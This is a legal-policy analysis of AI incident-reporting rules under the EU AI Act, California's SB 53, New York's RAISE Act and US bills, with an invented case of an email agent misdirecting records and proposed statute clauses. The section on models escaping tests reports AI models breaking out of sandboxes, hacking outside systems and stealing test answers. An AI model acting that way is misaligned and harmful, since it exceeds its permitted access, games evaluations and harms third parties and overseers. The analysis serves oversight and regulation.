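The choice between a simple request and a formal decision could determine what a company may lawfully disclose. A company that answers a simple request probably can't use the GDPR's legal-obligation basis for personal data in its reply, because it was free to refuse. A formal decision would remove that problem by obliging the company to answer. This supports the argument that legal duties open access to data, at least for data that are not sensitive.

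Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the confidentiality rule, officials must protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need, and delete that data once it is no longer needed. They may still exchange information with other authorities and issue warnings. These provisions give independent researchers no right to see what the Commission receives, unlike the Digital Services Act's procedure for platform data.

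Companies get less protection from lawsuits. The Commission's template for reporting serious incidents includes an assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But the assurance doesn't bind a court, and the AI Act doesn't bar a report from being used as evidence. An injured person could use the new Product Liability Directive to ask a court to order the company to disclose its copy of the report.

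The AI Office also collects information from sources other than developers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a complaint form for the public, a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on general-purpose models. Reports made this way could reveal an incident that a developer failed to report.

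### California and New York

SB 53 covers developers that have used at least 10²⁶ operations to train a model, or have begun training on that scale. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth, a model using deception to get around its developer's controls, covers some near misses, but only if the event shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Bad medical advice that injures one user isn't a critical safety incident, though it could be a serious incident under the AI Act.

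A developer must report a qualifying incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the office needs only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined up to $1 million for each failure to report. These developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks they have identified from using their own models internally.

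SB 53 can also turn a company's promises into duties. Each large developer must publish a safety framework and faces the same fines if it fails to follow it. A promise in the framework to investigate a certain kind of failure is therefore enforceable, unlike the commitments to the White House. However, a developer can promise less, since it writes the framework itself and can change it if it publishes its reasons.

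California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but the office that receives them may share them with other state agencies and the federal government. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies. The law doesn't bar anyone from using a report in a lawsuit. It can't override the Stored Communications Act.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's general public-records law already allows agencies to withhold trade secrets if releasing them would substantially harm a company's competitive position.

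### Voluntary access in Washington

The federal government has relied on voluntary access to models. In June 2026 an executive order called for a framework that would let officials examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. These examinations can reveal what a model can do, but they produce no data about what happens after release.

The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. Cooperation under such pressure is weak evidence of how much companies would share if they were free to refuse. The pressure also doesn't create an exception to the privacy rules in the Stored Communications Act, which an executive order can't amend. The Information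 reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

The Great American AI Act is still a proposal, so it imposes no duties. California has prepared for a federal reporting law by allowing its emergency office to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule.

### What the laws cover and protect

| | AI Act, Article 55 | AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | June 2026 order |
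|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Little effect before December 2027 | In force | Starts January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Incidents | Serious incidents | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | No reporting duty |
| Near misses | Some, through the Code | No reporting duty | Some cases of deception by a model | Similar to SB 53 | No reporting duty |
| Routine usage data | Only on request | The seller collects them; authorities can ask | No | No | No |
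| Privacy exception | GDPR legal obligation, but not enough for sensitive data | Same as Article 55 | No | No | No |
| Antitrust exemption | No | No | No | No | No |
| Liability shield | No | No | No | No | No |
| Confidentiality rule | Article 78 | Article 78 | Exempt from public-records requests | Trade secrets, at least | Terms not public |

The lack of antitrust exemptions matters little for these reports, because they go to governments. The lack of liability shields is more surprising, because the 2022 US law on cyberattacks keeps compulsory reports out of court, and even a medical-device maker can deny that its report admits fault. Legislators have required AI developers to report but have not given them most of the protection that other industries receive, so these laws will show how much compulsion can achieve largely on its own.

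### When models escaped from tests

Events in the summer of 2026 tested how far the new duties reach. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. According to The Next Web, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test.

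Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

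The developers published their accounts voluntarily, but they had less choice than that implies. Hugging Face's co-founder had already suspected that a leading AI lab was behind the attack, so OpenAI's role might have become public even if it had said nothing. A victim that notices a break-in can also disclose it.

SB 53 probably didn't require developers to report most of these incidents. Nobody is known to have been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining category covers models that deceive their developers. It excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but that exclusion may not apply here because these tests were apparently meant to measure hacking skills. Escaping from a test environment isn't necessarily deception, however, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. OpenAI's models were cheating, which is closer to deception, but the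 incident would still have to demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgement first. California keeps the reports confidential, so outsiders can't check whether any company filed one.

The RAISE Act was not yet in effect. In Europe, the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cyberattacks, which would apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because they signed it. But the legal duty depends on whether a break-in caused one of the harms in the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Stolen personal data might amount to a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, while stolen test answers probably would not.

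### Does the research exemption apply?

One of the AI Act's two research exemptions, Article 2(6), covers models that a company developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It fits these cases badly if the models were, or were meant to become, commercial products.

Article 2(8) is the more serious obstacle. It excludes research, testing and development of AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". If a model was already on sale in the EU on the day of the test, the test did not come before its release. The exemption looks stronger if the company was testing an unreleased version. Models that a developer already uses for its own everyday work are harder to classify, because supplying a system for a company's own use in the EU can count as putting it into service.

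The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial outside a laboratory or simulation. If a model attacks a real company during a simulated test, the developer could argue that this exclusion doesn't apply, because it had planned a simulation and an accident doesn't change the kind of test it was running.

The Commission can also point to Article 55, which requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. According to a recital, they should also report serious incidents that development causes. These words would have little purpose if everything before release were exempt. One way to reconcile the provisions is to exempt work on a developer's first such model but not tests by a company that already has one on the market. That reading would favour the Commission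 in these cases, since all four companies sell advanced models, but no court has ruled on it.

### The Commission's inquiry

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin, who relied on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 9 October, the European Commission convened its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

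This sequence is unusually useful evidence because the Commission sought information about the same events first by voluntary request and then by compulsion. It suggests that voluntary disclosure left something out, but the Commission hasn't published what was missing or what the companies later supplied. The companies may have been unwilling to share the information, or their lawyers may have wanted a formal request before releasing confidential material. Only the first explanation would show that compulsion was necessary.

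Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Unnamed people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. The reported plans don't include Meta or Google.

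That theory concerns how the companies managed risk, so the Commission could pursue it even if no break-in met the definition of a serious incident. It could then obtain the test records through its investigation, even though Article 55 did not require the companies to report the events. If the case fails because of the research exemption, the Commission will depend on what developers and their victims choose to reveal about pre-release tests.

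## One AI incident followed through the law, and what a monitoring statute would need

Most AI failures will be more ordinary than a model breaking into another company. The following case is invented. A frontier developer sells small businesses an AI agent that reads their email, keeps their customer files and sends invoices. After an update, the agent sometimes mixes up contacts who have similar names and sends one customer's records to another. Over nine days it misdirects 1,400 messages from 60 businesses, including a physiotherapy practice in Hamburg and an accountant in Fresno, California. Nobody is physically hurt. The developer's engineers trace the fault to how the model compresses its memory, and they suspect that rival models have the same fault.

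California's SB 53 wouldn't require a report, because the agent injured nobody and didn't deceive its developer. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable incident, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). In the EU, the incident might count as serious, because data protection is a fundamental right. Ordinary data-breach laws could apply too. The Hamburg practice would generally have 72 hours to tell its data protection authority, and the Fresno accountant might have to notify clients. But those notices mainly cover whose records leaked rather than why the model failed.

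### Four flows of data under three kinds of law

A regulator would need the developer's logs to find the cause, and competing developers would need a warning to prevent a repeat. Independent researchers would need records to check the developer's explanation, and the government would need monthly usage statistics to judge how common such errors are.

The table compares three legal positions. Under a promise, the developer has said it will share all of this, but no law requires it to. Under a bare duty, the EU and the US Congress have each required developers to report such incidents to a regulator, without mentioning privacy, competition or lawsuits. Under the third position, each has required all four flows and written the necessary exceptions and protections into the law. The Californian results assume that the Stored Communications Act covers the agent, which courts haven't settled.

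| Flow | Promise | Bare duty to report | Duty with exceptions and protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs to a regulator | Mostly blocked, though the developer can describe the fault | Ordinary German data can go; German health data can't, and Californian messages may not | Yes, but German and Californian logs go to different regulators |
| Warning to rivals | Lawful if it is purely technical | No change | Required, with an antitrust exemption |
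| Records to researchers | Some Californian account data, but little else without consent | No change | Yes, for approved projects in a secure system |
| Monthly usage statistics | Lawful if the developer chooses | No change | Required in the same form from every company |

The bare duty changes only the first row, because it covers only the report to the regulator. In Germany, the developer handles the practice's records on the practice's behalf, and the GDPR lets such a company use the data only as its customer instructs, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. The duty fits that exception, but a permission might not, because it wouldn't require the disclosure. The patients' notes still couldn't be disclosed, because a bare duty lacks the safeguards that the GDPR requires for health data.

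If Congress required disclosure without making an exception to the Stored Communications Act, the two laws would conflict, so a cautious lawyer would tell the developer to leave the messages out.

Researchers could receive some Californian data that a regulator couldn't, because the Act restricts the sharing of account records only when the recipient is a government agency. The developer's customer contracts might still forbid this.

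The developer can lawfully release the warning and the statistics in all three columns. If it has promised them and doesn't release them, privacy and competition law are poor excuses. For the statistics, almost all the benefit of the third column comes from requiring the developer to release them.

Even under the third column, the logs couldn't all be put in one place, because Congress can't override the GDPR and the EU can't override the Stored Communications Act. The two regulators could still compare findings. As Arnold and Llerena point out, the AI Act allows European authorities to exchange confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements.

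The developer can sometimes avoid the privacy problem by testing the agent with two invented contacts, Anna Maier and Anna Meyer. If the agent confuses them, the developer can share that test with anyone. But if the fault appears only after months of real correspondence, investigators will need the logs.

### Two bills to borrow from

Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in 2026 contain much of the wording a statute would need. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to report to the Commerce Department. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give them 72 hours and cover the theft of a model or the loss of control over it, even if nobody is hurt. The House referred both bills to committee (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026; LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

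Neither bill clearly covers the invented incident. Both focus on national security, public safety and catastrophic risk, while an agent that misaddresses invoices is faulty rather than out of control. A monitoring statute would need a broader scope and seven main clauses.

### Clause 1: data fields and recipients

The law should list what the developer must send. In this incident, that would include the number of messages and businesses affected, the exact model version and the changes in the update. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep a change log for each version, which can show whether an update introduced a problem.

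Each field in an incident report needs a definition. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's template includes an incident's "end date" but doesn't define it. In the invented case, the end date could be the day the developer repaired the agent or the day the last stranger deleted a patient's notes.

Drafters must also choose between fixed categories and free text. Categories make reports comparable and keep out private details, but a new kind of fault may not fit any of them. The first report could use categories, and a written explanation could follow. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the proposal, has since suggested standard fields that all three kinds of report could use.

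The statute should also specify who receives which data. The regulator would get the fields and could request the logs, which the developer would have to preserve. Approved researchers would work on records in a secure system, and competing developers would get only a technical description. Preparing separate versions costs money, but sending everyone the fullest version would expose far more personal data.

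Stein and colleagues suggest that the monthly statistics include fields such as the volume of use by industry and region, and how far applications use tools such as web browsers. If the agent sent 40 million messages that month, its 1,400 errors would amount to 35 per million. A rival with 2,800 errors in 400 million messages would have twice as many errors but a fifth of the error rate. This comparison assumes that both companies detect errors equally well, and Abraham and colleagues list differences in detection and reporting among the main reasons raw counts mislead.

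A binding duty to report reduces commercial secrecy. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, has a section on voluntary reporting of AI adoption and use. Voluntary reporting doesn't force companies to reveal their markets, but it leaves out any company that prefers not to take part.

### Clause 2: a threshold and a channel for near misses

Each of the 60 businesses had about 23 misdirected messages, which might fall below any sensible threshold. EU rules for financial firms deal with this by adding together incidents that share a root cause, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes. An AI statute could do the same.

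A reporting threshold can also be too high. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) argues that the AI Act's test for critical infrastructure, a "serious and irreversible disruption", would miss failures such as a gradual decline in a network's service. Arnold and Llerena object to requiring reports only once a company has established deception or increased catastrophic risk, because officials need the report to find out whether either is present. They would require reports of unexpected events or events that reveal a safety failure.

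Vague reporting rules are easier to evade. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares nine American industries and describes how carmakers exploited unclear rules about defect documents. Some denied that a problem concerned safety, and one later recalled cars for the same problem. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow list of harms and revising it as reports come in. With a narrow list, though, the first new kind of failure may go unreported.

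The AI Incident Reporting Act has a useful test for near misses. A developer must report if a serious event was reasonably likely and only circumstances unrelated to its safeguards prevented it. The bill applies this test to threats to national security and public safety, but it would also work for lesser harms. The developer should report if the agent addressed a patient's notes to a stranger and the message bounced because the address was out of date, but need not if its own filter stopped the message.

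That test limits the number of reports, but it lets the developer decide what was luck, and it misses cases where a safeguard only just worked. A voluntary channel could collect those cases. However, aviation's success with voluntary reporting may not carry over to AI. NASA runs a similar system for railways, and Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 US railway companies had joined. They also find that reporting systems rarely achieve both learning and accountability, which is a reason to keep the voluntary channel separate from the regulator. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a confidential reporting hub, probably at NIST.

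### Clause 3: the privacy laws it overrides

The AI Incident Reporting Act requires a "detailed description" of each event but makes no exception to the Stored Communications Act. A monitoring statute should allow the developer to send the listed data to the named recipients despite the Stored Communications Act. The European version would need a clear legal obligation for ordinary personal data, and a separate exception with safeguards for health data and other sensitive information.

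Congress could list each law it is overriding, or use a general phrase such as "notwithstanding any other law". A list may omit a state privacy law that later blocks a report. The general phrase is safer for the developer, but it also overrides protections that nobody in Congress has considered. A reasonable compromise is a general override that applies only to the listed fields and recipients.

The law could also require the developer to disclose data in stages, starting with a description, then logs with the names replaced by codes, and the original messages only if investigators couldn't otherwise find the cause. Each stage takes time, and the names matter in this incident because their similarity triggered the fault.

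### Clause 4: limits on reuse

The AI Incident Reporting Act would stop governments from using a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. The bill has no similar rule for people whose data appear in a report, and it would let the Commerce Department pass reports to police and intelligence agencies. If the Fresno accountant's files suggested that a client had evaded tax, the bill wouldn't stop the police from using them.

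A monitoring statute should bar officials from using the logs against users, perhaps with an exception for an imminent threat to life. Officials would sometimes have to ignore evidence of a crime, but without the rule, people would have good reason to avoid any product whose logs might reach the government.

The bill's protection for the developer would also make enforcement harder. If the developer's report revealed that it had skipped its usual tests before the update, a regulator would need other evidence to penalise it. Legislators could make an exception for reckless conduct, but companies would then write more guarded reports.

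The statute also needs to set a date for deleting personal data. Keeping the data longer lets investigators return to a case when a similar fault appears, but it increases the damage a leak could do.

### Clause 5: warnings to rivals

The antitrust bill of July 2026 covers six kinds of risk, and the invented fault seems to fit none of them. A broader exemption would protect any exchange about how a fault works, how to test for it or how to repair it, but not exchanges about prices, customers or release dates. Five Republicans and four Democrats had co-sponsored the narrower bill in the House, according to FYI's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026).

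Congress could permit the warning or require it. Permission works for engineers who want to help each other, but this developer might prefer to stay quiet. It has repaired its own agent, and if a rival's agent starts leaking records, the rival's customers may switch to the developer's product. A duty to warn would counter that incentive, but it would also tempt companies to send long, vague notices so that nobody could accuse them of hiding anything.

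An agency could pass on the warning instead, as Bommasani and colleagues suggest, but if it took two weeks to do so, the warning would come too late for a fault that lasts nine days. The statute could allow direct warnings and require the sender to copy the agency, which would forward the warning to everyone else.

### Clause 6: a shield that leaves claims for the harm intact

The AI Incident Reporting Act would keep a developer's report out of court, along with anything written solely to prepare it. The developer could still be held liable for the incident if someone proved the case from information "obtained independently of the report". A client of the Fresno accountant could therefore rely on the misdirected email and the original logs.

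That helps only clients who know what happened, so the statute should require the developer to preserve the logs and help its business customers identify and notify the people affected. The shield would still make some deserving claims harder to prove, but a company couldn't hide an engineer's ordinary work notes by attaching them to a report.

Legislators must also decide whether the shield should cover late reports. If missing the deadline forfeits all protection, companies have a strong reason to report on time, but a company that has already missed it has less reason to report at all. Reducing the protection gradually after the deadline would preserve some incentive to report.

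### Clause 7: limits on searches and statements

In the United States, the statute should not require developers to search customers' messages for crimes, because courts may treat these as government searches under the Fourth Amendment. It could require a developer that knows of a fault to look for other cases of it. Searching the logs for confused contacts would be easier to defend because it is a check on the product.

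To stop developers from simply not looking for faults, the law could require checks on a random sample of the agent's actions, with only the totals going to the government. Sampling costs money and will miss rare faults.

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, also limits what the government can force a company to say. Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and providing it is not unduly burdensome. A rule requiring a company to report the number of misdirected messages would pass that test, but a rule requiring an essay on whether the agent endangers society might not.

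### Would the government be reading private conversations?

A government that can demand logs to investigate a fault may later want them for other purposes. Clients give an accountant details of their income, and patients tell a physiotherapist about injuries they have hidden from an employer. Some people would stop confiding in these services if they thought officials might read the records, even if officials rarely did.

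The design above already addresses much of this objection. Conversations stay with the developer unless investigators need them for a particular incident, and the monthly statistics contain no conversations. The statute could also require a judge to approve each request for original messages, though this would cause some delay.

But a later legislature can repeal a limit on reuse, and users may never learn that an official has broken it. Experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues also warned that reports could leak and that attackers could target the reporting system. The most reliable protection is therefore to collect less, though investigators will then be unable to explain some faults. The objection is decisive against sending the government a continuous copy of everyone's conversations, but much weaker against sending it a count of misdirected messages.

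### Could anyone read all the reports?

Reports of near misses could overwhelm a regulator. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from health care that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. At that ratio, 100 harmful incidents a month would mean up to 30,000 near misses. AI agents may eventually file reports themselves, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that any system for agent reporting needs ways to pick out informative reports and block floods of spurious ones.

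Grouping reports by cause would help most. The 1,400 misdirected messages would become one report with a count attached. Raising the threshold would also reduce the number of reports, but it would hide harms that look trivial one at a time and are serious in total, a problem that Sidhu and colleagues raise. When grouping reports, a developer may wrongly assume that two faults have the same cause, so it should keep the individual records to let an investigator separate them.

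The FRONTIER Act would require the agency's staff to review every report from a developer but let them choose whether to review reports from the public. Reviewing every developer report is manageable because few companies train frontier models. But a customer might notice a fault before the developer does, and staff might never read the customer's report. Software could sort the public reports by product and type of failure, and staff could read a random sample to check what the software missed.

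### Would agencies have the staff to act?

After reading a report, someone has to question the developer, test the repair and decide whether to warn others. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that running the compulsory US system for reporting cyberattacks will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits will probably be far greater. A law for frontier developers would cover far fewer organisations, so it should cost much less. But the specialists it needs are scarce, and AI companies can pay them more.

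Fees could cover part of the cost. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee, but only enough to run a register of their names and owners. Congress could extend the fee to cover incident review. The bill would also let state attorneys general receive the reports, which would add staff but give more people access to sensitive information.

Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports stay with a state agency that has little authority, society bears the burden of reporting but gets few of the benefits. They want states to share reports with federal officials, and they suggest that outside auditors do detailed investigations. These auditors would need to be independent of the developers they examine.

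Experts consider the work worth paying for. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank ways of making AI more secure. Sharing information about threats and incidents came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The study concerns security rather than ordinary faults, and some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services.

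A reporting duty may also help before an agency acts on any report. Wei and Heim describe a 2023 study by Kesari of American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies improved their security to avoid having to report. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when thieves had taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw complaints about data breaches fall by 13.1%.

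This is encouraging for the invented case, which is itself a kind of data breach. But deterrence will fade if companies learn that nobody follows up on reports. A legislature with little money should therefore start by requiring incident reports from the largest developers, and add the monthly statistics once the agency has staff who can use them.
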